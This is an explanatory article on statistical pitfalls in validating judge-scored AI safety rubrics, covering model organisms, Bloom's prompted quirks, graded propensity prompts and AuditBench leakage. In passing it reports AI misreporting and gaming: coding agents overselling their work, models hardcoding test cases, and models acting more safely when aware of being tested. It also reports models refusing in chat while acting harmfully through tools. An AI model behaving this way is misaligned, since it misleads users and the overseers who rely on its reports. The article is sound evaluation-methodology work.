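# Statistical pitfalls in validating AI safety rubrics with designed experimental conditions

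## What it means to validate a safety rubric

A safety rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring how safely an AI system behaves. Each rubric criterion describes one thing to look for in a transcript, such as whether the system admitted a mistake. People can do the scoring, but usually another language model, called the judge, does it.

Developers act on rubric scores. Anthropic, for example, has used Petri, a set of judge-scored tests that it released in October 2025, in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone reading such a score before a model's release wants to know how the model will act afterwards, in situations the test did not contain. Validating a rubric means collecting evidence that its scores support predictions about that behavior.

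The evidence for a rubric often comes from an experiment in which researchers deliberately make a few versions of a model safer or less safe (designed conditions) and have the judge score each one. They then check whether the scores correlate with a behavioral outcome, meaning the conduct that the rubric should predict, measured in separate tests. A high correlation can mean that the rubric works, but it can also result from how the researchers set up the experiment. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some statistics and a careful definition of "works".

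### How a judge applies a rubric

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria, each a plain-language statement with a numerical weight for its importance. Rubrics vary a lot in how detailed they are. The current version of Petri, documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has 38 built-in dimensions, including unprompted sycophancy and awareness of being tested. Petri's judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10, with a written justification that cites specific messages.

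Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses a much longer rubric for overselling, where a coding agent gives the user a more favorable picture of its work than the evidence supports. The judge first collects every claim the agent made about what it had done. It then checks each claim against the relevant tool output in the transcript and decides whether the output contradicts the claim or the agent never ran the check. For example, an agent oversells if it writes "all tests pass" without having run any tests. Next, the judge excludes honest hedges and clearly labeled estimates. It writes its reasoning before answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the behavior is present, whether that was hard to decide, and whether the case is severe.

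Evidence that a rubric works applies only to the judge it was tested with and the kind of material it was tested on. The rubric and the judge together make up the measuring instrument. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) writes the score of a response x to a prompt p as J(p, x; r), where J is the judge and r is the rubric, so changing the rubric changes the instrument even if the judge stays the same. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) kept its rubric fixed and compared judges of different sizes. The smallest judge gave a mild rating or a pass to 44% of the cases that the strongest judge rated critical or high, while two mid-sized judges did so about 10% of the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on 2,458 pairs of one criterion and one long agent output, and found the judges less reliable on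 coding work than on research reports.

### Why scores need checking against behavior

Many safety tests score what a model writes, but an agent can do much of its harm through tool calls, the structured commands it uses to operate other software. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through tool calls. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched harmful requests in plain chat and again with tools available, and used a program to check the tool calls against 20 forbidden actions.

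| Model | Refused harmful requests in chat | Made an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% |

Of the five models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B tied for the highest refusal rate in chat. With tools, however, Qwen3-14B had the worst record, and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat ended in an unsafe call. Command R's low figure should also be interpreted with care, because the model used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

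### Correlation, p-values and confidence intervals

The standard deviation measures spread, and is roughly the typical distance of a value from the average. In the same table, the five refusal rates average 65%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The unsafe-call rates average 29%, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

Correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. For each model, take the distance of its refusal rate from the average refusal rate, and multiply it by the distance of its unsafe-call rate from the average unsafe-call rate. The product is positive if the model is above average on both or below average on both, and negative otherwise. Adding up the products and dividing by a measure of the two spreads gives

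r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

where x and y are the two rates for each model, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The result always lies between −1 and 1. At either extreme the points fall exactly on a straight line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation at all. If refusing in chat predicted safe action, r would be well below zero here, since more refusals would go with fewer unsafe calls. The five pairs of rates give r = 0.13. (Gupta, Saha and colleagues do not report this figure, but it follows from their published rates.) When x is a rubric score and y a behavioral outcome, r is the validity coefficient of the rubric.

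With so few models, a correlation can easily arise by chance. The p-value is the probability of getting an r at least this far from zero if the two quantities were unrelated. Here it is 0.84, so unrelated quantities would produce an r at least this far from zero 84% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A small p-value makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, including a flaw in the design.

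A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true figure, calculated by a method that captures the true figure in 95% of studies over the long run. For the five models, the interval runs from −0.85 to 0.91, so chat refusals might predict tool safety well across models, or not at all. The estimate of the gap within each model is much more precise because it rests on 384 matched sets of requests, and its 95% intervals extend no more than 9 points either side. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that they typically report a single figure with no interval.

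### Reliability, agreement and validity

Calling a rubric "validated" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Reliability means that scores repeat. In *Bloom*, a tool for generating behavioral tests, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had several judges score the same 50 transcripts five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. Repeating only the judging misses how the tested model's behavior varies between runs, so Gautam and colleagues reran the whole procedure. A safe model's score from a single run typically differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. With nine runs, the difference fell to 0.9 points.

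Noise of this kind limits the correlation a validation study can find. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that the correlation between a measure and an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. If the reliability is 0.40, the maximum correlation is about 0.63, even when the outcome contains no error. High reliability does not guarantee validity, since a judge that gave every transcript a 7 would be perfectly repeatable but could not distinguish safe transcripts from unsafe ones.

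Agreement with human raters is a separate matter. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues labeled 40 transcripts by hand and found a correlation of 0.86 between their ranking and that of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists scored 100 agent transcripts without seeing the judge's scores, and their scores matched the judge's exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. The most common disagreement was the judge giving full credit for a half-met criterion.

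Raw percent agreement overstates a judge's reliability when one answer dominates. Two raters who each marked a random 95% of transcripts safe would still agree on about 90% of them. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Caban also points out that raters can agree perfectly about misleading material.

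Construct validity concerns whether a score measures the attribute it is named for. Roy and colleagues give the example of a rubric for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers. A judge using it may reward a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return electronics when the shop allows 30, in which case the score measures fluency. Weights can also reduce construct validity. Aich and colleagues examined 48 expert-written rubrics for work tasks and found that 10 gave heavier weights to requirements that a panel of simulated experts considered less essential.

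Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast behavior measured separately, in the population where people will use the rubric. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, tested this unusually directly. It examined 13 cases in which a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one ChatGPT model to the next. The company's usual tests, built from prompts that earlier models had failed on, predicted the direction of change correctly in 7 of the 13 cases, about as often as guessing would. Three of the six misses were ties, where the tests had caught no failures in either model. Having the new model write the next reply in real past conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13.

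Terminology varies. Both *Measuring what Matters* (2025) and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) list predictive validity as one component of construct validity. It is still useful to separate predictive validity from the other components, because a measure can pass the usual construct checks and predict badly. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The answers were moderately consistent, and the questionnaires correlated with one another largely as theory predicts. But the scores did not match the models' behavior when writing reference letters or recommending neighborhoods, and for sexism and racism the relation was the reverse of what was expected.

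The word "separately" in the definition also matters. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models' descriptions of their own sycophancy matched their behavior only when both came from the same session, although a similar match for honesty held across separate sessions.

### Why researchers use designed conditions

Serious misbehavior is rare, which is one reason it is hard to test a rubric's predictions by scoring many ordinary models, meaning models as developed and deployed, and seeing which ones misbehave. In the production traffic that Williams and colleagues analyzed, rates for different kinds of disallowed content ranged from about 0.1 to 110 per 100,000 replies. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, a researcher who reads 100 replies from a model has about a 1% chance of seeing even one case. Nearly every model in such a study would have a perfect record, leaving too little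 variation to measure a correlation between rubric scores and misbehavior.

Some milder faults are common enough that a rubric for them could be tested on ordinary models from the start. Transluce, for example, found severe overselling in 1.8% of public coding sessions and less serious overselling in another 32.9%.

The other obstacle is that nobody knows the true disposition of a deployed model, so the rubric's scores can't be checked against it. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues give this as their reason for building models with known quirks. They wrote system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation) to produce ten odd behaviors in Claude models, hid the prompts from the judge, and compared each altered model with the original. The scores distinguished the altered model from the original in nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, where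 the researchers learned only from reading the transcripts that the original model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

Gautam and colleagues faced a similar problem, because a Norwegian public agency choosing between models may find no labeled safety test in its language. They therefore checked their scoring method on models whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They claim only that this check shows the scores respond to the model's behavior and not just to noise. They leave it to the agency to judge whether the scores reflect safety in Norwegian public services.

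### The running example

The following study and its numbers are invented. A team has written a rubric with 12 criteria and wants to know whether scores on ordinary conversations predict how a model acts as an agent. The behavioral outcome is the rate of safe behavior in separate agentic test scenarios, where the model can use tools. The team sets up six conditions: two models built to misbehave, two ordinary models, and two built to be especially careful. Each condition supplies 100 transcripts, and one judge model scores both the conversations and the scenarios.

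The team averages the rubric scores within each of the six conditions and compares these averages with the rates of safe behavior. It finds a strong positive correlation (r = 0.93, p = 0.007). If scores and behavior were unrelated, a study of this size would produce a correlation this strong about seven times in a thousand. When the team tests the 12 criteria one at a time, 7 are significant. These results seem to show that the rubric can rank new models before release, and that those seven criteria are the ones that predict safe behavior.

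That conclusion could be wrong for four reasons. The team's conditions differ more widely than ordinary models do, and this range enhancement raises the correlation. The correlation is also condition-level, so it rests on only six data points, however many transcripts the team collected. The same judge scored both the conversations and the scenarios, so its errors could push both sets of scores in the same direction, which is a shared-judge confound. Finally, running 12 separate tests increases the probability that at least one criterion will be significant by chance.

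## Building the conditions and knowing what a contrast between them shows

Before scoring anything, the team in the running example had to make four versions of a model that differed from the ordinary ones. Researchers usually do this in one of two ways. They can write a system prompt that tells the model how to behave, which takes minutes and leaves the underlying model unchanged. Or they can train the model further, on examples of the behavior or on documents that describe it, which can produce a disposition that isn't stated in any instruction. Safety researchers often call these altered models "model organisms", after the lab mice and fruit flies that biologists breed. They then check whether the rubric's scores differ between the versions they made to differ.

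### The known-groups test

Psychologists use the same kind of check on questionnaires and call it a known-groups test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how Thurstone and Chave tested a questionnaire on attitudes toward the church by comparing the scores of church members with those of people who did not attend. The questionnaire was meant to measure attitude rather than attendance, but the two groups would be expected to differ in attitude, so equal scores would have cast serious doubt on it.

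A failed known-groups test is therefore informative. If an honesty rubric gives the same scores to a model instructed to lie and to the original model, either the rubric misses the lies or the model did not follow the instruction, and reading the transcripts will usually show which.

Passing a known-groups test is much weaker evidence, because groups that differ in one respect nearly always differ in others. Ten-year-olds read better than six-year-olds and have bigger feet, so shoe size would pass the test as a measure of reading ability. It would still be useless for finding the best reader in a class of ten-year-olds. Similarly, a safety rubric may separate a model built to deceive from one built to be careful, yet fail to rank two models that a developer is considering releasing.

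Cronbach and Meehl also warn that scores can match groups too closely. Churchgoers and non-churchgoers overlap in their attitudes, so their scores should overlap too. They write that an intelligence test item that correlated 0.95 with age among elementary school children would "surely be suspect". Designed conditions often overlap less than natural groups do, so a close match is less surprising. But a close match may also mean that the rubric is detecting some by-product of how the researchers made the conditions.

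In the running example, the team correlated its rubric scores with safe behavior in separate agentic scenarios. It built four of its six models to be different, so the correlation mostly describes the contrast between groups and adds less to a known-groups test than it seems to. The two ordinary models can't show on their own whether the rubric ranks ordinary models correctly. Any two points lie on a straight line, so unless they tie on one of the measures, their correlation is exactly 1 or −1 however good or bad the rubric is.

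### Ten prompted quirks in Bloom

Bloom has the most thoroughly documented known-groups test of any judge-scored safety tool. Given a description of a behavior, it writes scenarios that might draw the behavior out. A language model then plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues prompted Claude models to show ten quirks, including flattery, defending the interests of inanimate objects, and hardcoding test cases, which means writing code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. For each quirk, they generated 50 conversations with the prompted model and 50 with the unprompted one, and repeated this three times. Their main measure was the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that scored 7 or higher. The scores separated the two versions for nine of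 the ten quirks, and giving Bloom example transcripts made no noticeable difference.

Anthropic published approximate rates for each quirk, and the rates for four of the quirks appear below. Ranges cover the runs with and without example transcripts. The self-promotion figures come from runs with examples.

| Quirk | Unprompted model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Defending inanimate objects | 0% | 68–72% |
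| Deferring to users | 0% | 43–45% |
| Hardcoding test cases | 39% | 86–87% |
| Self-promotion | 65% | 57% |

The rates show that a prompt doesn't reliably produce the intended behavior, so researchers have to check the transcripts before treating the conditions as known groups. Self-promotion is the clearest case, but the prompt for deferring to users also worked less than half the time. For a quirk called contextual optimism, 60% of the prompted model's transcripts scored between 1 and 3, and only 24% scored between 7 and 9. Labeling every transcript from that condition "optimistic" would have mislabeled most of them.

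Gupta and colleagues hid the quirk instructions from both the judge and the model that conducted the conversations, so neither could identify the version just by reading them. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as the baseline unless it was already known to have the quirk, in which case they used Claude Sonnet 3.7. That choice suits a test of whether Bloom responds to a difference, but it also makes the test easier than a comparison of ordinary models, where researchers can't replace a model whose score makes the comparison harder.

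Separation also depended on which model conducted the conversations. For one quirk, a tone that grew peppier as the conversation went on, the prompted and unprompted versions differed by about 1 point on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 conducted the conversations and by about 6 points when other models did. A rubric can therefore fail a known-groups test because the conversations did not elicit the trait.

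Agreement with the human ranking also depended on the choice of judge. On the 40 hand-labeled transcripts, Claude Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.86 with the human ranking, compared with 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. The developers had refined the judging instructions by studying the two Claude models' mistakes, and they think this partly explains why those models did best. They had also picked the 40 transcripts from across the range of scores. Claude Opus 4.1 and the human raters agreed most consistently on transcripts at the two ends of that range, with scores of 1 to 3 or 7 to 10.

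Good agreement at the extremes suits Bloom, which mostly counts how often a score passes a threshold. It is less reassuring for a rubric that must rank ordinary models, because two such models may differ mainly in mild or ambiguous cases. Strong prompts tend to produce few such cases, so a judge can do well on a known-groups test without being tested on them.

### Conditions graded along a scale

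Two conditions can show that scores change when a trait changes, but researchers need conditions in between to show whether scores change in step with the trait. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) built a series of such conditions for 12 models and four tendencies they call propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about.

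Each propensity has seven system prompts, numbered from −3 to +3. The risk prompt at +1 gives the model a "mild preference for certainty and avoiding risk", the one at +3 makes the preference absolute, and the negative levels do the same for taking risks. Each model was also run without any of these prompts.

They then measured each version with easy multiple-choice questions, 1,412 in all. The scoring rests on the idea that each question tolerates a certain range of bias. Suppose a model has to choose the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100. If the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. GPT-4.1 read a rubric describing the seven levels and rated each question for the lowest level, b₁, and the highest level, b₂, at which a model would still answer correctly. The probability of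 a correct answer is then

P(correct) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

where θ is the model's own level and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The number a sets how steep the curve is, and A scales the result so that it peaks at 1. The probability is highest in the middle of the tolerated range, about one half at either edge, and close to zero far outside it. To estimate θ, the researchers look for the value that makes the model's actual pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

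The measured levels mostly followed the prompts. The correlation between instructed and measured level was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Extraversion was much harder to control, and only 4 of the 12 models reached 0.9 on it. For one Nemotron model, a single condition lowered the correlation to 0.12. The prompt for extreme introversion gave a measured level of +2.74, close to the extraverted end of the scale. The other six conditions alone give a correlation of about 0.90. A team that ran only the two extreme prompts on this model would have labeled one condition with the opposite of its measured behavior.

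A high correlation can hide problems too. These are the levels for GPT-4o on the preference for red:

| Instructed level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured level | −2.83 | −2.32 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 2.85 |

The correlation is 0.96, yet the three middle prompts had practically the same effect. The model behaved as if there were three settings: blue, neutral and red. A rubric that gave the three middle conditions the same score would be right, but a researcher who trusted the instructed levels would wrongly mark it down. Researchers therefore need to check how far each graded condition actually moved the model's behavior, without using the rubric under test.

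Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right on other tasks, first from ratings of how much each question demands of 18 abilities, and then with propensity ratings added. They measured the program's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasting scores 1.

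One test used 360 questions. The accompanying passage did not answer half of them, so a model prone to ultracrepidarianism (giving answers beyond what it knows) should do badly. Adding ratings for that propensity raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on the prompt. Another test used six existing benchmarks, including questions from the LSAT and the SAT. When the program had to forecast results on a benchmark it had not trained on, propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 (p = 0.007), with gains for 10 of the 12 models. When it had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

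The improvement on unseen benchmarks is useful but small. It shows that knowing how much bias a question tolerates helps predict whether a given model will answer it correctly. A safety rubric needs evidence that a model measured as more reckless on one set of questions will take more risks than other models elsewhere. This result doesn't provide that evidence, because the propensity ratings describe the questions and the researchers assessed the forecasts separately for each model.

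### Recovering the labels of generated questions

In October 2026, a group that included several of the same researchers published rubrics for 28 propensities, ranging from risk aversion to Machiavellianism, along with 8,376 questions (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*). GPT-4o wrote each question to separate two neighboring levels of one propensity, and recorded the range of levels at which a model should answer correctly. GPT-5.1 then read the rubric and the question, without seeing the recorded range, and gave its own range.

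The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Coming within one level is easy in this design because the stored ranges take only six forms, in equal numbers. A rater who answered "−2 to +2" every time, without reading the questions, would be within one level at both ends for four of the six forms, or 67% of the questions. The rate of exact matches varied from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy.

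Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence that the rubrics measure how AI systems behave. One language model wrote questions to fit the levels and another used the rubric to recover the levels, so a match shows that both interpreted the scale in the same way. No model under test answered the questions. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't estimate any system's propensity and that there is no ground truth for the correct range. They leave the quality of the rubrics to later experiments. A check like this can catch confusing wording early and with little effort, but it can't replace a known-groups test, let alone a test of prediction.

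### Side effects of a manipulation

When researchers make a model less honest, they may also make it less coherent, less obedient or more long-winded. If a judge reacts to any of these changes, rubric scores will differ between the conditions even if the judge does not detect the dishonesty.

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), Fitz, Romero and colleagues measured such side effects for personality prompts. One prompt described the model using adjectives for low conscientiousness, including extremely messy, irresponsible, lazy and careless. Scores on safety tests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell substantially. If a rubric distinguished the careless version from the original, the difference in scores might reflect bad ethics or bad answers in general.

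A different prompt combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high neuroticism. It cut scores on a test of everyday moral judgment by 26.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 22.0 points for Llama-3-70B, while MMLU scores fell by less than 3 points. This condition is much better for validating a safety rubric, because competence barely changed. Both prompts asked for low conscientiousness but differed in their side effects, so researchers can't infer side effects from the name of a trait and have to measure them for each condition.

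Traits that seem unrelated to safety can also affect it. Prompts for high extraversion lowered three models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, by 4.6 to 9.4 points.

Training can do damage that a prompt does not. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, compared three public collections of altered models with the models they came from. The first contains models trained to play characters, such as a poetic or a loving one. The second, AuditBench, contains models with hidden flaws for testing auditing methods. The third contains models that misbehave more broadly after being trained on narrowly harmful material.

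Most of the altered models did nearly as well as the originals on MMLU. But they followed instructions less reliably and predicted ordinary web text less accurately, and almost all had less coherent preferences, meaning they chose less consistently between options. No altered model stayed close to its original on the whole set of tests. MMLU alone is therefore a poor check, since a condition can pass it and still differ from the baseline in ways a judge would notice.

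Reading the outputs revealed stranger faults. An AuditBench model trained to defer to users was built from a model that reasons in a marked-off section before it answers. The original model used that section properly every time, but the altered one did so only 56% of the time and sometimes filled it with meaningless fragments. Several AuditBench models also leaked their training documents, which described a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 outputs from models based on Qwen-14B, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. The team examined 300 of these leaks and judged 41% completely unrelated to the prompt. About half of the unrelated ones also restated the model's hidden flaw as if it were an established fact.

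Leakage of this kind harms a validation study more than general clumsiness does. If the model describes its own flaw in a transcript, a judge can give the transcript a low score without seeing any flawed behavior. Ordinary models have no such documents to leak, so that clue would be missing when the rubric is used in practice.

Several readers replied to Arcadia Alignment, and some disagreed. One of AuditBench's creators said they had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, in a new format with no reasoning section, which probably broke the models' reasoning. Their main results came from Llama models, and they expected other reasoning models to hold up better. Another reader was less optimistic because they had found that training a reasoning model on answers without reasoning can damage it badly, although the damage varied between runs.

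A third reader thought that only the loss of coherent preferences indicated a real problem. The reader argued that accuracy on web text is a poor measure for models trained to follow instructions, and that MMLU scores dropped very little except in characters nobody would expect to answer exam questions well, such as the poetic, humorous and flattering ones. In this reader's view, the models' quirks were more conspicuous than is ideal for testing auditing methods, but the models were not broken. A fourth reader reported that leakage was also widespread in public model organisms outside AuditBench.

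The objections are a reasonable defense of these models for their makers' purposes, but they help less with validating a rubric. If a poetic model follows instructions badly because of its poetic style, that may not be a defect, but it is still a difference between conditions that has nothing to do with safety. The explanation from AuditBench's creator is more useful for validation because it traces one side effect to a training format that another team could avoid.

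A manipulation can also have the side effect of changing how aware the model is of being tested. A prompt that urges a model to be especially careful, for example, might also make it suspect a test, and it could then behave well because of that suspicion. When Gupta and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for favoring itself in decisions, transcripts in which the model seemed more aware of the test tended to show less favoritism. Bloom's judge can score signs of awareness separately from the main behavior. Comparing those scores between conditions would show whether the manipulation changed the model's awareness, at least where the model voices its suspicions.

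### When the rubric repeats the instruction

A contrast can also arise because the researchers wrote the rubric and the manipulation from the same description. Suppose a prompt tells a model to praise the user's ideas lavishly, and a rubric criterion penalizes such praise. The contrast then shows that the model followed its instructions and that the judge recognized the praise. It reveals little about flattery in ordinary models, which might flatter by leaving out a serious objection.

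Bloom's validation had this overlap by design. Gupta and colleagues prompted each model with the exact description they gave Bloom to generate scenarios. Hiding the prompt from the judge kept it from seeing what the model had been told to do, but the scenarios, the scoring and the behavior still came from the same description. This is a fair first test of a tool meant to measure whatever behavior a researcher describes, but it is weak evidence that a rubric predicts behavior nobody has described in advance.

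The personality study has a similar overlap in its manipulation check. To check that their prompts worked, Fitz and colleagues gave the models a questionnaire. Prompts for low, medium and high levels of a trait reliably pushed the answers toward 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale. But a model told that it is extremely lazy and disorganized can disagree with "I get chores done right away" just to stay consistent with the prompt, even if its disposition hasn't changed. The safety tests are better evidence that something changed, because their questions don't paraphrase the adjectives in the prompts.

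In the study of graded prompts, the prompts and rubrics also overlap in their decision rules. The +2 risk prompt instructs the model to pick the safer option unless the risky one has a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. The rubrics published later with the battery define level 2 in much the same way, as a bias that is overridden only when the stakes are very high. The close match between instructed and measured levels may therefore partly reflect how well the models followed a rule stated in the prompt.

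Before running anything, researchers can compare the prompts with the rubric's criteria and mark every phrase or example that appears in both. They can also give a judge the transcripts without the rubric, ask it to guess which condition each one came from, and read its reasons. If the judge mostly cites slogans from the prompt, those slogans probably also contribute to the difference in rubric scores between conditions.

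### Conditions that separate the explanations

Cronbach and Meehl illustrated the remedy with an invented example. A test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. To find out, an investigator could make students sweat with a financial threat instead. If the test measures ambition, the correlation should change. The investigator could also check that the test is unrelated to things that go with ambition, such as career goals. Both steps have counterparts in designing model conditions.

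A placebo condition disturbs the model as much as the real manipulation does but doesn't change the trait. For a prompted condition, the placebo can be an equally long and forceful prompt about something harmless, like always mentioning the weather. A prompt that sounds neutral may still change the model. When Fitz and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to be neither high nor low on any personality trait, its TruthfulQA score rose by 3.9 points. For a trained condition, researchers can train the same model for the same time, in the same format, on documents about a fictional AI with a harmless habit. The placebo model may leak its training documents and lose coherence, as the real one does. If its rubric scores also drop but it behaves as safely as before, the judge is reacting to the leaks or incoherence.

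Teams that build several quirks already have most of the placebos they need. A team with Bloom's ten prompted models could score each one for the nine quirks it was not given, for 90 more comparisons. A model told to defend inanimate objects should not score as much more deferential than the original model. If it does, either the prompt changed more than intended or the judge penalizes anything odd.

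It helps to induce the same trait by several independent methods, because each method has its own side effects. A team studying deception could prompt one model to deceive, train another on examples of deceptive conduct, and train a third on documents describing an AI that deceives. The prompted model may repeat its instructions, and the third may reproduce text from its documents. If scores track behavior under all three methods, no single side effect explains the result. The methods have to differ in substance, because three prompts written by the same author with the same examples amount to one method.

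Intermediate doses can also reveal mismatches between the trait and side effects such as leaked documents or broken reasoning, which may appear abruptly or grow at a different rate from the trait. Testing only the two extremes would miss this. Researchers can create intermediate doses by varying the wording of a prompt, as in the seven-level study, or the amount of training. They should expect noisier scores at the middle doses. When Gupta and colleagues repeated each of 50 scenarios five times, scores were stable for scenarios that always or never drew out the behavior, but varied widely between runs for those with middling averages. A middle dose therefore needs more transcripts for an equally precise average.

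The simplest way to keep the rubric and the conditions from sharing wording is to have different people write them. They agree beforehand only on the trait's name and a one-sentence definition, and neither sees the other's examples. If both use language models to draft, they should use different models, because the same model given the same definition may well produce the same examples for both. The drawback is that the two people may understand the trait differently, and a poor result could then reflect that difference. This would be worth discovering, because people who later use the rubric will not have its author's examples in mind either.

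### Rebuilding the conditions in the running example

The team's six conditions can't distinguish a rubric that measures safety from one that measures damage to the model or repeats the team's instructions. The team could keep its two ordinary models, rebuild the other four and add new conditions. The table shows what each change would test.

| Change | Result that supports the rubric | Result that counts against it |
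|---|---|---|
| Add a version trained or prompted on something harmless | Scores change only as much as safe behavior does | Scores fall while safe behavior stays the same |
| Build one misbehaving model by prompt and the other by training | Scores follow behavior in both | Scores are low only in the prompted model |
| Add half-strength versions of the misbehaving and careful models | Scores move in step with behavior | Behavior changes at half strength but scores do not |
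| Have someone who has not read the rubric write the prompts | The correlation stays about as high | The correlation drops sharply |

Each comparison checks a change in scores against a change in measured behavior, not against the label the team gave the condition. This matters most for the placebo, because harmless training can make a model clumsy, and a clumsy model may also act less safely with tools, for instance by deleting the wrong file. Lower scores would then be correct, and the team should worry only if scores fall by more than the change in behavior explains.

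The agentic scenarios need the same protection as the rubric. If the prompt for the misbehaving models gives hiding a failed task as an example, and one of the scenarios involves a failed task, the prompt also determines part of the scenario results. Rubric scores and scenario results could then correlate highly because the same instruction controls both. Whoever designs the scenarios should therefore work without seeing the prompts.

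The team also found that 7 of its 12 criteria were significant, and it can check each of these against the prompts. Suppose one criterion measures whether the model admits its mistakes, and the team's prompt instructed the misbehaving models never to do so. That criterion was almost certain to distinguish the conditions. The trained model is a fairer test of it, provided that the training examples showed other kinds of misconduct and had nothing to do with admitting mistakes. If that model behaves unsafely in the scenarios but admits its mistakes as often as the ordinary models do, the team has no good reason to think that this criterion predicts safe behavior.

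## Deciding how far apart to set the conditions

A team that builds its own conditions also decides how far each one departs from a model's ordinary behavior. A prompt that tells a model to lie whenever it can will spread the scores more widely than a prompt that tells it to round numbers in its own favor. The wider spread usually gives a higher correlation, even when the rubric is no better at predicting behavior.

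The six averages in the running example show how this happens. Rubric scores run from 0 to 100, and the rates of safe behavior come from the agentic scenarios.

| Condition | Rubric score | Safe behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving model 1 | 32 | 31% |
| Misbehaving model 2 | 40 | 50% |
| Ordinary model 1 | 62 | 81% |
| Ordinary model 2 | 68 | 68% |
| Careful model 1 | 76 | 76% |
| Careful model 2 | 82 | 90% |

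The rubric scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Suppose that scores for the models developers deploy have a standard deviation of only 5 points. The team wants a rubric that works on those models, but the correlation of 0.93 comes from the more varied set.

### Why spread raises a correlation

The best-fit line for the six points has a slope of 1.02, so each extra rubric point goes with about one more percentage point of safe behavior. The points don't lie exactly on the line, and their vertical distances from it are called residuals.

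The square of a correlation is the share of the outcome's variance (its standard deviation squared) that the line accounts for. Safe behavior has a variance of 477 across the six conditions. The line accounts for 415 of that, a share of 0.87, and the residuals account for the other 62. The correlation is the square root of 0.87, which is 0.93.

Now suppose that the same line and the same residual scatter hold for deployed models. The slope is still 1.02, so a one-point difference in rubric score still predicts the same difference in safe behavior. But the deployed models' rubric scores have only a quarter of the spread, so the line accounts for a sixteenth as much variance, which is 26. The residuals still contribute 62. The line's share of the variance falls to 26 out of 88, or 0.30, and the correlation falls to 0.54, even though the rubric is the same.

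The general formula follows from the same steps. If r is the correlation at the old spread and u is the new standard deviation of the scores divided by the old one, the correlation at the new spread is

r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

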